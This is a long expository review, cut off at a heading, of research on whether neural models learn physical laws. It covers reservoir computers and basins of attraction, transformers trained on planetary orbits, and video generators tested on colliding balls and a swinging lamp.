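In *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, Zhang and Cornelius (2022) found that a reservoir computer can need such a long warm-up that its prediction is of little use. They made the task as easy as they could by training each reservoir on one trajectory of the magnetic pendulum, tuning its settings for that trajectory, and testing only whether it could reproduce the same trajectory. In their main example, the predictions failed unless the warm-up lasted about 6 time units, or 300 readings. Shortly after that, the bob no longer had enough energy to leave the magnet it was circling, so an observer could have identified the outcome without the model. Other starting positions gave the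 same pattern, and doubling the number of nodes did not help.

### The need for the exact force

A newer design, *next-generation reservoir computing*, needs almost no warm-up. It replaces the random network with a list of functions of the current state and a few earlier states, and predicts the next state as the current state plus a weighted sum of these functions. It resembles SINDy but keeps all the terms and usually includes earlier states. Zhang and Cornelius tried several lists of functions on the magnetic pendulum, where guessing would pick the correct magnet a third of the time.

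| Functions in the list | Share of starts with the correct magnet |
|---|---|
| Polynomials up to the third degree | Very low, as most predictions ran off to infinity |
| 1,000 functions shaped like a magnet's pull, centred at random points | 53% |
| The exact forces of the three magnets | 98.6% |
| The same forces, with each magnet's coordinates off by up to 0.01 | Below 50% |

With the exact forces, the model reached 85% after training on one trajectory, which ended at one magnet. This agrees with the first theorem, since the right terms were in the list. But an error of about 1% in the magnets' positions ruined the forecasts. Any model would lose some accuracy this way, because even a physicist's equations would give wrong answers near the basin boundaries if the magnets were slightly misplaced. When the bob hangs higher above the magnets, the basins are simpler, and the functions shaped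 like a magnet's pull did much better, but the polynomials still failed.

The same problem occurred in a ring of nine coupled oscillators, so it isn't limited to magnets or to intricate basins. Each oscillator responds to the sine of the difference between its phase and its neighbours' phases. A model whose list of terms included those sines of differences was right more than 99% of the time, while one given only the sines and cosines of the individual phases did about as well as guessing. Since sin(p − q) = sin p cos q − cos p sin q, the second model needed products of its terms, but its list contained none and it had no way to multiply them.

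The models' fit to the training data was excellent throughout and revealed none of these failures. That fit measures only one-step predictions, and in rollouts the models often predicted the wrong magnet even from starting states they had trained on. A reservoir computer needs either a warm-up that nearly reveals the answer or the exact form of the law it is supposed to learn, two problems that Zhang and Cornelius call "catch-22s."

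### A reservoir that found the second dip

Zhang later co-wrote *Learning Beyond Experience* (Norton, Zhang and Girvan, 2025), which reached a more hopeful conclusion. The study used the same Duffing oscillator as Göring and colleagues, with the same friction and dips. The researchers trained a reservoir of only 75 nodes on ten trajectories that all ended in the left dip. After a warm-up of ten readings, it predicted that balls could also come to rest in the right dip, and roughly where. Of 36 sample forecasts from both basins, one ended in the wrong dip. Reservoirs that received only the ball's position, not its velocity, also did well, and most of their mistakes were near the boundary between the basins.

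Success depended on the range of starting positions and velocities in the training trajectories, which at first was −10 to 10. With a range of −6 to 6, the reservoir still found the second dip but made mistakes on distant starts. With −4 to 4, it failed and predicted a nonexistent resting place near x = 1.1. Once the range reached about 7 in each direction, reservoirs trained on one basin were as accurate as those trained on both. When the range was narrow, even many trajectories did not help much.

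For the magnetic pendulum, Norton and colleagues trained a 2,500-node reservoir on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet, and used a warm-up of 100 readings. The reservoir predicted the correct magnet for 67% of 90,000 starting positions, compared with 47% for choosing the magnet nearest to the bob at the end of the warm-up. The predicted map of the basins resembled the real one, and only nine forecasts ended away from a magnet. Individual forecasts were unreliable in the outer regions, where the basins interweave most finely.

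### Do the results conflict?

The 2025 results conflict with the broad impression from the 2024 experiments that reservoir computers can't find an unseen basin. They don't contradict the second theorem, which proves only that a flexible class of models contains some that fit one basin and fail in another. The two Duffing experiments differ in several ways.

| | 2024 experiment | 2025 experiment |
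|---|---|---|
| Training trajectories | 4, each lasting 40 time units | 10, each lasting 5 time units |
| Area of the region with the test starts | 40 | 400 |
| Nodes | 500 | 75 |
| Warm-up | 1 reading | 10 readings |
| Penalty on large output weights | No | Yes |
| Score | Statistical and topological error | Share of starts sent to the correct dip |

The range of the training data is the most likely explanation, because Norton and colleagues showed that narrowing it was enough to make their 2025 reservoir fail. The reservoir failed when its training trajectories started inside a square of area 64, and the 2024 test region had an area of only 40. If the 2024 training trajectories also started in that region, the 2025 reservoir would probably have failed when trained on them too.

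The length of the recordings may also matter. Near the bottom of a dip, friction shrinks the swing in proportion to e^(−t/4), so less than 1% of it is left after 20 time units. About half the readings in the 2024 recordings therefore come from a ball that has almost stopped, and a least-squares fit gives them the same weight as those from the wide early swings. The 2025 recordings contain only the first 5 time units.

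A warm-up of one reading leaves the reservoir's memory almost empty. This could easily push a forecast near the boundary into the wrong basin, but it is a less convincing reason for missing an entire attractor. Norton and colleagues suggest that the penalty on large weights may favour simple laws that hold more widely, but they leave this for future work. Training the 2024 reservoir on the 2025 data would show how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from the method.

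Any of these scores would reveal a missing dip in the Duffing oscillator, so the choice between them matters little there. It matters more for the magnetic pendulum. Near one of the two unseen magnets, the reservoir predicted that the bob would circle in a small loop forever, but the real bob comes to rest. Norton and colleagues counted such forecasts as correct if the bob stayed within 0.25 of the resting point. The same forecasts would count as wrong under the topological error, because a loop has a Lyapunov exponent of zero and a stable resting point has only negative ones. The looser score is reasonable for someone who only needs to know which magnet the bob ends up at, but passing it is weaker evidence that the reservoir has captured the law.

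These results make the first catch-22 look less severe, but they don't eliminate it. A warm-up of 100 readings lasts 2 time units, a third of what the earlier reservoirs needed in the main example, and the nearest magnet at that point is still a poor predictor of the outcome. The much richer training data may explain the improvement, since the earlier reservoirs were trained on only one trajectory, which covers little of the four-dimensional state space. Accuracy still depended on the length of the warm-up, falling from 67% with 100 readings to 57% with 50 and 54% with 25.

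The Duffing oscillator's symmetry makes the test somewhat easier. Its law stays the same if x and v both change sign. A reservoir with no offsets b would have this symmetry too, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), and would produce a mirror image of any dip it learned. The 2025 reservoir had offsets, so learning one dip didn't guarantee the other, but they were fairly small, and the reservoir may still have tended towards symmetry. Two dips of different depths would make a more convincing test. The magnetic pendulum avoids this problem, since its pattern of three magnets changes when x and y both change sign.

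### Unseen and hidden attractors

The correct-library case also explains an earlier success. Gauthier, Fischer and Röhm (2022), in *Learning unseen coexisting attractors*, studied a four-variable system with three attractors. On one, the state winds around a doughnut-shaped surface without ever repeating exactly. The other two are chaotic. They trained a next-generation reservoir computer on a single trajectory that led to the doughnut-shaped attractor. When started elsewhere, the model followed a true chaotic trajectory for about 30 time units (7.6 Lyapunov times) and then stayed on the correct attractor. Its long-run averages on both chaotic attractors were within about 1% of the true values. On a detailed map of the basins, it assigned about 90% of the points in the chaotic basins to the correct attractor.

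The system's only nonlinear terms are products of two variables, and Gauthier and colleagues chose their list of functions to match. Training therefore only had to find the coefficients, as it does for SINDy with the right library. In 2021 the same researchers had tried a traditional reservoir computer on this system, trained on data from one of the chaotic attractors. It also found the others, but its total error was about 100 times as large. Its warm-up took 1,000 readings, or 200 time units. By then the system had approached its final attractor, so the traditional reservoir could not have predicted the basins.

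A model can also reproduce an attractor well and have the wrong surroundings. Researchers often find attractors by starting near an unstable resting state, such as the top of the hump, and following the motion from there. An attractor is *hidden* if this method can't find it because its basin doesn't reach close to any resting state. Zaman, Khan and de Jong (2026), in *Reconstructing hidden attractors with reservoir computing*, trained reservoirs on a chaotic system called NE6:

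dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = z,  dz/dt = −y − xz − yz − 0.75.

At a resting state, all three rates would be zero. The first two equations then require y = 0 and z = 0, but that makes the third rate −0.75. NE6 therefore has no resting states, so its attractor is hidden.

The reservoirs were networks of coupled oscillators, and the researchers tried each design at the same 420 settings. They looked for settings at which the reservoir was chaotic, matched two long-run statistics of NE6, and had an attractor that their searches could not reach from any resting state. Only one setting met all these conditions when every oscillator was connected to every other, compared with 14 when the oscillators were connected in a ring. Many of the other reservoirs forecast NE6 well over short periods but had resting states that NE6 lacks. In one case, the researchers added recordings of the approach to the attractor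 to the training data, which moved the extra resting state but did not remove it.

Zaman and colleagues then changed the equation of one oscillator in the ring so that the reservoir had no resting state for any choice of output weights. The number of settings that met the conditions rose from 14 to 47. Part of this increase was automatic, because every attractor is hidden when there are no resting states. But among the chaotic reservoirs that passed the hiddenness check, the share that also matched both statistics rose from 16% to 33%. The change guarantees only that the reservoir, like NE6, has no resting states, so its basins could still have the wrong shape.

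## Planetary orbits: Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This let him predict where a planet would be without knowing what moved it. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that pulls every pair of bodies together, and the same force also explains comets, tides and falling apples. For a single planet the two methods give the same predictions, so a neural network that forecasts orbits accurately might have learned either method, or neither. Researchers have tried to find out which by training transformers only on lists of positions.

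### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and up to ten planets, which orbited the star without pulling on one another. The researchers recorded positions once a week in half the systems and once every six months in the other half, then joined each system's positions into one sequence.

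A transformer reads and predicts *tokens*, which are items from a fixed list. To turn coordinates into tokens, the researchers divided the range from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the average distance from the earth to the sun) into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide. They trained the network on 20 billion tokens, and its only task was to predict the next token.

On solar systems that were not in the training data, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for and 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. The network therefore predicted well from new initial conditions within the training range, which the standard predator–prey network failed to do.

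### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then asked how the network would handle new tasks. Under Newton's laws, the future of a planet and its star depends only on their state, which consists of their relative position, their relative velocity and their masses. If the network also works from this state, it should need only a few examples of some new quantity that depends on the state, and should fill in the rest accordingly. The *inductive bias probe* tests this as follows:

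1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its components.
2. Calculate the quantity at one point in each of 100 orbits.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples, which means training it a little further.
4. Use the copy to predict the quantity at points it has not seen.
5. Repeat all this for 100 invented quantities, which gives 100 fine-tuned copies.
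6. For pairs of unseen points, measure how similar the copies' predictions are, and compare this with a simple model that receives the true state.

The probe checks whether the copies give similar answers for similar states and different answers for different states. It doesn't mark individual predictions right or wrong, because a hundred examples are consistent with many possible answers. Suppose two recordings of the same planet, one with weekly observations and one with observations every six months, end at the same moment. The sequences look quite different, but the final state is the same, so a network that works from the state should give nearly the same answer for both.

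The transformer did badly, often giving similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in very similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier version, with two bodies of similar mass and two labelled points in every orbit, but the results were still poor.

It is less clear how much a poor score matters in practice. The researchers ran the same probe on networks trained on the board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of discs on the board. They report that networks with better scores also learned new tasks about the board better. But they give the correlations between score and accuracy (0.48, 0.65 and 0.96) without a sign, and recalculating them from the paper's tables gives negative values of the same size. Networks with higher scores therefore tended to do worse, although a single untrained network accounts for much of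 this pattern.

A network can do poorly on the probe and still have learned a lot that helps with new tasks. The Othello transformer is the simplest example. Its score for treating identical boards alike was about 0.70 with or without training on Othello games, and its score for telling different boards apart was lower with training (0.62) than without (0.84). Yet on one of the new tasks, the trained network scored 96% and the untrained one scored 75%.

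### Five formulas for one force

The test of forces is easier to interpret. Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet of our own solar system, with the true force supplied at 1% of the points. The predicted forces were poor, often with the wrong direction as well as the wrong size. As a comparison, they used a very simple model that received the true state, found the two labelled points with the most similar states and averaged their forces. It did well, so the labels were sufficient for a model that works from the state.

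They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. To summarise its predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a readable formula, on each of five random samples of 1,000 predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
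| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

None of these formulas makes physical sense. Three of them leave out distance and can only vary between about 0.54 and 1, while the real force in these systems varies by a factor of many thousands. When the researchers applied the same search to the predictions of the simple model with access to the true state, it returned Newton's law for all five samples.

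The five formulas show that the predicted forces don't follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five different laws. Vafa and colleagues therefore go a bit too far when they conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned network, and the samples are random draws from the same pool of predictions. A formula search always returns a formula, and if the predictions follow no simple one, the result will depend on which points happen to be in the sample.

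The test itself is also open to objection, because the simple model received the planet's mass and the transformer received only hints of it, in two labelled points per test system. The mass varied by a factor of 10,000 in the simulations, but the transformer could infer almost nothing about it from the planet's positions. A heavier planet feels a stronger force but is also harder to accelerate, so its mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier star.

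This can't explain the whole failure, though. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses. Both bodies in such a pair move visibly, so both masses can be inferred from their orbits. The resulting formula was m₁/eʳ, simpler than the others but still wrong.

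### A network with Newton's laws built in

An earlier network had recovered the correct law from orbits, but with much more physics built in. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies: the sun, the planets and the larger moons. For every pair of bodies, their network calculates an interaction from the displacement between them. It applies this interaction to one body and the opposite to the other, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the interactions on each body and divides the total by a number specific to that body, following Newton's second law, acceleration equals force divided by mass. Training adjusts both the interaction and the 31 numbers to match the observed accelerations, with the sun's number fixed at 1.

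The researchers then ran a symbolic regression on the interaction and got

F = −G m₁m₂ **r**/r³,

where **r** is the displacement and r is its length. This is Newton's law with its direction included. The masses were off by 9.1% on average. When the researchers put the formula in place of the neural network and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The planets in the transformer's training data had the same problem.

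The network's own rollouts drifted from the true orbits after several months. The formula was much more accurate, and with the refitted masses it was as accurate as Newton's law with the correct masses. The simple formula smoothed out the network's small errors, and it can also be used at distances where the network had no data.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have found the law without these built-in assumptions, which did not include the inverse-square form. Many force laws fit a single circular orbit, but far fewer can account for both moons close to their planets and planets far from the sun, as the one function learned here had to. So orbits contain enough information to find the law of gravity, at least for a network that, unlike an ordinary transformer, can only make predictions by computing forces.

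### Bins and accumulating errors

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for weaker assumptions that would get an ordinary transformer to learn forces. They trace the original network's failure to three design choices: the 7,000 bins, the build-up of errors when a network predicts continuous coordinates instead, and the network's long *context*, the past positions it can see.

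A transformer represents each token, here a position bin, by a list of adjustable numbers that start out random. The network therefore has to learn from the data which bins are neighbours, for example that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues found that the published network of Vafa and colleagues had learned this only roughly. The best linear fit from a bin's numbers to its position had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted with the fitted positions looked like a few fuzzy clouds of points.

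In smaller experiments with sine waves, they found that the unexplained share of the variation in position, 1 − R², followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Fewer bins help a great deal, but bins that are too wide make the predictions coarse.

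Liu and colleagues call a poor map a "deal breaker" because a network needs the distance to calculate the force. But the poor map can't be the whole explanation. An R² of 0.86 leaves a typical error of 37% of the spread in positions, while the network's forecasts were accurate to within 1% of that spread. Its later layers must recover the positions in a way that a linear fit to the first layer misses.

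The alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors grew during a rollout until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Bins limit this growth a little because they round every prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Adding random noise to the past positions during training solved the problem, since the network then learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins for every amount of training data.

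The network still had not learned forces, however. For that, Liu and colleagues also had to shorten its context.

### Why two past positions are enough

Let **r**ₙ be the planet's position at step n, and let h be the time between steps. If h is short, the position one step later is approximately

**r**ₙ₊₁ = **r**ₙ + h**v** + ½h²**a**,

where **v** is the velocity and **a** is the acceleration at step n. The position one step earlier is

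**r**ₙ₋₁ = **r**ₙ − h**v** + ½h²**a**.

Adding the two equations removes the velocity. With Newton's law for the acceleration, the result is

**r**ₙ₊₁ = 2**r**ₙ − **r**ₙ₋₁ − h²GM **r**ₙ/rₙ³,

where M is the mass of the star and rₙ is the distance from it. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends the path towards the star.

Liu and colleagues used simulated orbits with GM = 1 and h = 0.2. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, with the planet now at (1, 0) and previously at (0.9801, −0.1987). The straight line leads to (1.0199, 0.1987). The pull of the star moves this 0.04 to the left, to (0.9799, 0.1987), and the true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). Nothing that happened before the last two positions matters. (On the tightest orbits in the data, a planet passes the star so quickly that this simple formula fails at h = 0.2. Two positions still determine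 the orbit, but the network has to learn a more complicated rule.)

Two positions are enough only because GM is the same in every orbit. In the original data, the star's mass varied, and finding it takes a third position, which shows how much the path bends and therefore how strong the pull is. The bins make this bend hard to detect. At the earth's distance from the sun, a week of gravity bends the path by about 0.0145 AU, roughly the width of one bin. At Jupiter's distance, the bend is about one twenty-seventh of a bin. A network can detect such a small bend from binned positions only by combining many of them, so the long context also helped compensate for the bins.

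### Forces with a short context, ellipses with a long one

Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and for properties of the ellipse, namely the lengths of its long and short axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. This vector points from the star towards the planet's closest approach and is longer for more elongated orbits.

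| Context | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Context lengths between these two gave intermediate results. Liu and colleagues conclude that a network with a short context calculates forces, as Newton did, while one with a long context fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve, as Kepler did.

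The long-context network also made better forecasts, because a prediction from two positions is very sensitive to errors in them. If the positions have independent errors of equal size, the straight-line part of the update, 2**r**ₙ − **r**ₙ₋₁, has an error about 2.2 times as large, and the error grows with every step. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of the errors. Choosing between the two networks by forecast error on familiar orbits would therefore favor the one that fits ellipses.

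### What probing and fine-tuning can show

The force probe's R² of 0.999 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network could have the force completely wrong for distant planets and still get this score. The pull is more than a thousand times stronger at the closest point in these orbits than at the farthest, and R² depends mostly on the large values. By a rough estimate, an R² of 0.999 leaves a typical error of about 0.07, nearly as large as the weakest pull in the data, which is about 0.08.

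A probe may also find a quantity that the network doesn't use, as Kutluozen and colleagues showed with an untrained network. The long-context network provides a partial check. It also receives the planet's latest position, which is enough to calculate the force when GM is fixed, but its score was only about 0.9. The short context therefore seems to change what the network calculates. Probing an untrained network in the same way would show how much of the 0.999 score comes from training.

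Vafa and colleagues prefer fine-tuning to probing because a probe may recover several descriptions of the state from a network without showing which one the network uses. For example, a planet's position and velocity determine both the force on it and its elliptical orbit, so a probe could recover both. Fine-tuning shows how the network applies what it has learned to a new task.

But fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor result may come from the extra training and not from what the network had learned before. A network might also have a good description of the orbit that is hard to convert into forces from a few examples. A network that fits ellipses, for instance, would have to calculate the planet's position on the ellipse, its distance from the star, and then the inverse square of that distance. A network that had learned Kepler's method well would therefore be expected to predict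 forces poorly after fine-tuning.

The two studies also never applied both tests to the same network. Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune their short-context network on forces or run the inductive bias probe on it, so it might fail those tests, as the original network did. Their task was also easier, with one planet, one time interval and a star of fixed mass. A more direct test of either explanation would change the internal activity that corresponds to the force and check whether the predicted path bends by the right amount.

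### Is an ellipse-fitter wrong?

Newton's law implies that a single planet bound to its star moves in an exact ellipse. It also implies that the line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which determines when the planet reaches each point on the ellipse. A network that has learned both rules correctly predicts a bound planet's motion from any starting state. If someone only needs forecasts for such planets, it has captured the law as well as a network that calculates forces.

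It is wrong only outside that domain, so only a test outside it can distinguish the two methods. The table compares an ideal ellipse-fitter given 100 positions with an ideal force model that is given two positions and has learned that GM = 1.

| Change | Ellipse-fitter | Force model |
|---|---|---|
| A different bound orbit | Correct | Correct |
| A sudden push | Wrong while it still sees positions from before the push | Correct as soon as both positions follow the push |
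| A push beyond escape speed | Wrong, since the path is no longer an ellipse | Correct, if its force is right at greater distances |
| A heavier star | Could be correct, since the past positions show the timing | Wrong |
| A second planet with a noticeable pull | Wrong | Wrong, unless it receives the other planet's position and adds its pull |

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 at speed 1, and a forward push raises its speed to 1.1. Its new orbit is an ellipse that reaches out to 1.53 and takes 42% longer. If a network has 100 positions in its context, most of them would at first come from the old circle, and the last of these would drop out only after more than three of the old orbits. With a context of two positions, they would be gone after two steps. If the push raises the speed above 1.41, the planet never comes back, and no ellipse fits its path.

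However, a network could pass the test with the smaller push without calculating forces. Any network whose input is only two positions recovers quickly from a push, even if it has memorised which position follows each pair. The harder test is a push that sends the planet farther out than any planet in the training data, because a table of memorised positions has no entries at those distances.

The heavier-star case shows that the force model isn't always better. Doubling the star's mass doubles the bend in the path, but a model given only two positions can't compare its prediction with the result. A model with a longer context could detect the difference, but only if the stars in its training data had different masses.

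Adding a second planet is the classic test of Newton's theory, but the effect is small. If the second planet has a thousandth of the star's mass and is half as far from the first planet as the star is, it pulls on the first planet only 0.4% as hard as the star does. In a short forecast, this effect might be smaller than the model's ordinary error, so the test needs either a long forecast or a heavier second body.

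### Later tests on changed orbits

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned forces would generalise far beyond its training data, while one that fits curves would not, but they didn't test this. In the nearest later work, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of about 109 million parameters on orbits and then changed the conditions. All their networks use bins and a long context, so the results apply to networks like the original one and not to the short-context network.

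One test included a second planet that exerted no pull, so the first planet's true orbit did not change. The plain network's squared error rose from 5.5 to 197 AU². Even 5.5 was no better than the error from assuming that the planet stands still, which was 5.1. A network that predicted each planet's movement relative to its star started with a much lower error, 0.66, but this also rose, to 5.0.

This failure doesn't show whether the networks learned Kepler's method or Newton's, because the new planet wouldn't have changed the forecast under either. The training data contained only one planet per system, so the extra positions probably disrupted how the networks processed the sequence. When Christou and colleagues ran the network separately on each star-planet pair, the extra planet no longer changed the forecast. This fix works only for planets that don't attract each other.

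Their other results show that a network can forecast more accurately without getting better at predicting forces. Some of the networks were also trained to report the planet's angular momentum, which is conserved. Over five training runs, this lowered the average squared forecast error from 0.86 to 0.14 AU², though one very poor run of the plain network accounts for much of the gap. After fine-tuning on forces, both kinds of network were about equally bad at finding the direction of the force, scoring about 0.29 on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 is no better than chance.

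Christou and colleagues also fitted linear probes for the planet's acceleration to four networks, including their most accurate forecaster, without fine-tuning the networks. The probes did hardly better than always predicting zero. The long-context network of Liu and colleagues had scored about 0.9 for the force, but in a setup with continuous coordinates and a star of fixed mass.

Training the network to predict forces directly did not help either. When Christou and colleagues trained a network to output the true force as well as its forecast, its average forecast error over three runs was 4.9 AU², compared with 1.1 AU² for the plain network. The results varied so much between runs that the extra task may not have caused the larger error, but there is no sign that it improved the forecasts. The network could learn to output forces as a separate task and still forecast without using them.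 The network that Lemos and colleagues built could not do this, because it calculated every forecast from the forces.

No published experiment seems to have tested the speculation itself. An easy test would be to train the same transformer on the same orbits with context lengths of 2 and 100, then give the planet a push that takes it farther from the star than any planet in the training data.

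## Video models of colliding and swinging objects

Unlike the networks that learned orbits, which received positions as numbers, a video generator receives only pictures, so it has to extract the objects' positions and speeds from pixels before it can predict their motion. Most current generators are *diffusion models*, networks that start from random noise and remove it in steps until a video remains. Some developers present them as general simulators of the physical world, which would require their videos to obey physical laws even in situations the training videos did not cover.

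### Imitating the nearest example

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of coloured balls. Each video showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball thrown sideways and falling. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to show the speeds, and generated the other 29. In training, speeds ranged from 1 to 4 units per second and radii from 0.7 to 1.5 units. The out-of-distribution tests moved speed, radius or both outside these ranges, with speeds below 0.8 or between 4.5 and 6 and radii as small as 0.3 or as large as 2.

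The laws themselves don't change at these speeds. In a head-on collision between masses m₁ and m₂ with velocities v₁ and v₂, the first ball leaves with velocity

v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂] / (m₁ + m₂).

All the balls had the same density, so a model could infer their masses from their sizes. For any two balls, doubling both speeds before a collision doubles both speeds after it, so a model that had learned this rule at low speeds could apply it at high ones.

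Within the training range, the models were nearly perfect. For a ball at constant speed, the largest model tested on all three motions had an average speed error of 0.012 after training on 3 million videos, compared with 0.010 when the same method was used to measure speeds in the true videos. Outside the range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. Training on more videos did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model's error was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

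Other experiments by Kang and colleagues show what the models did instead of following the law. In one, the training balls moved at speeds of 2.5 to 4 and the test balls moved more slowly. A model trained only on balls moving to the right tended to speed up the slow ones. When the training set also included mirror-image videos, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction immediately after the three given frames. A model might produce this reversal if it continues the most similar training video, but not if it had learned a slightly inaccurate law of motion.

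In another experiment, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests, the model turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls. Similar comparisons suggested that the models match training examples by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape. Kang and colleagues suspect that this order depends on how many pixels would have to change. Changing an object's colour alters almost all its pixels, while turning a ball into a square alters only the corners. When the two shapes were a ball and a ring, which differ in many more pixels, colour no longer always took priority over shape.

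The models did generalise in some ways. They predicted collisions well at combinations of speeds missing from the training data, provided the training data surrounded those combinations. They could also combine familiar objects in new ways. In more complicated scenes, each with four of eight types of object, people judged 67% of the videos of new combinations to be physically abnormal when the model had trained on six combinations, and 10% when it had trained on 60.

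The study's project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, concludes that video generation "fails to learn physical laws from video data, even with scaling". This fairly describes the models tested, but their generating networks started from random weights and were trained only on simulated videos of simple shapes.

### A hanging lamp in an earthquake

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, a forced-response study from November 2026, adapted six existing video generators: Wan, Hunyuan, Helios, Cosmos, Kandinsky and SANA. The researchers froze the original weights and trained small add-on components on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They used the ordinary training objective for video, with no penalty for breaking a physical law.

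The lamp is a pendulum with a moving support. Its angle θ follows

θ̈ + 2ζωθ̇ + ω² sin θ = −(ü/L) cos θ,

where u is the sideways position of the ceiling, L is the length of a simple pendulum with the same period, ω² is gravity divided by L, and ζ = 0.005 sets the friction. The left side describes an ordinary pendulum with friction, and the right side is the effect of the accelerating ceiling.

The models received the first frame, the ceiling's motion (as a video with the lamp hidden and as a list of numbers) and two numbers for the lamp's length. They generated 12 seconds of video in two-second windows. Each window after the first started from the last two seconds of the model's own output, so the full video was a rollout. Friction is so low that a swing takes about a minute to shrink to 37% of its size. The shaking within one window therefore determines little of the lamp's motion, and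 the model has to carry the rest over from the previous window.

Before this training, none of the six generators produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. Afterwards, Wan's average sideways error in 400 new cases was 18.7 millimetres, slightly less than the width of a pixel. Four of the others had errors between 22 and 26 millimetres, and SANA's was 62 millimetres. A small error shows that the motion is close to the true one, but it doesn't show which laws the motion obeys, so the researchers tested three effects separately.

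### Resonance, the arc and the longer period

For small swings, the lamp responds to the ceiling like the ball in the bowl responding to a regular push. Suppose the ceiling shakes steadily at a frequency f, and the lamp's natural frequency is f₀. Without friction, a point at distance L below the pivot moves

1 / (1 − (f/f₀)²)

times as far as the ceiling. This is 1.33 when the ceiling shakes at half the natural frequency. At twice the natural frequency it is −⅓, so the lamp moves a third as far and in the opposite direction. Close to the natural frequency the swing becomes very large, which is called resonance. All six models reproduced this pattern, and their response at resonance was within 6% of the true one.

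The second effect comes from the rigid rod, which keeps the lamp on a circular arc. A lamp at distance D from the pivot that has swung sideways by x must also rise by

z = D − √(D² − x²) ≈ x²/2D.

If D is one metre, a sideways swing of 10 centimetres lifts the lamp by 5 millimetres, or a quarter of a pixel, and a swing of 30 centimetres lifts it by about two pixels. All six models raised the lamp at the right moments, which are the two ends of the swing. To check the height, the researchers compared the lamp's distance from the arc with that of an imaginary lamp that moves sideways correctly but never rises. Five models stayed below half the imaginary lamp's distance, but SANA reached 64% of it on the wider swings and failed the check.

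The third effect is that a pendulum's period lengthens at wide angles, which doesn't happen in a linear pendulum. With the ceiling still, the period should be 7.1% longer for a release from 60° than for one from 10°. Given two seconds of true motion ending at the point of release, five models reproduced this effect, with median lengthenings between 60% and 132% of the correct value. SANA reproduced the effect at 45° but not at 60°.

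The models might have copied the period from those two seconds. To check, the researchers replaced those seconds with the swing of a linear pendulum that ended in the same frame. If the models had been copying, the lengthening of the period would have disappeared. But the share of the lengthening that they reproduced fell by only 2 to 20 percentage points, and this drop faded within six seconds.

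| Effect | Squared displacement in training, relative to the swing | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear resonance | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Rise along the arc | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Longer period at wide angles | 0.74% | 5 of 6 |

The models learned the third effect from a signal that averaged only 0.74% over all the training windows. Most of that signal came from the 1% of windows in which the lamp swung beyond 45°, where the effect is much easier to see. Because training included these wide swings, the amplitude in the 45° test, and perhaps in the 60° test, was not new to the models.

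The pass mark is also lenient. A model passes if its period is closer to the real pendulum's than to a linear pendulum's, so it needs to reproduce only just over half of the lengthening in wide swings. The pendulum polynomial from Hills and colleagues' program, whose period grows about half as much as it should, would be on the borderline even though its law is wrong. A pass therefore shows that a model slows wide swings by roughly the right amount, but not that it has the pendulum's exact law.

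### Changing the shaking halfway through

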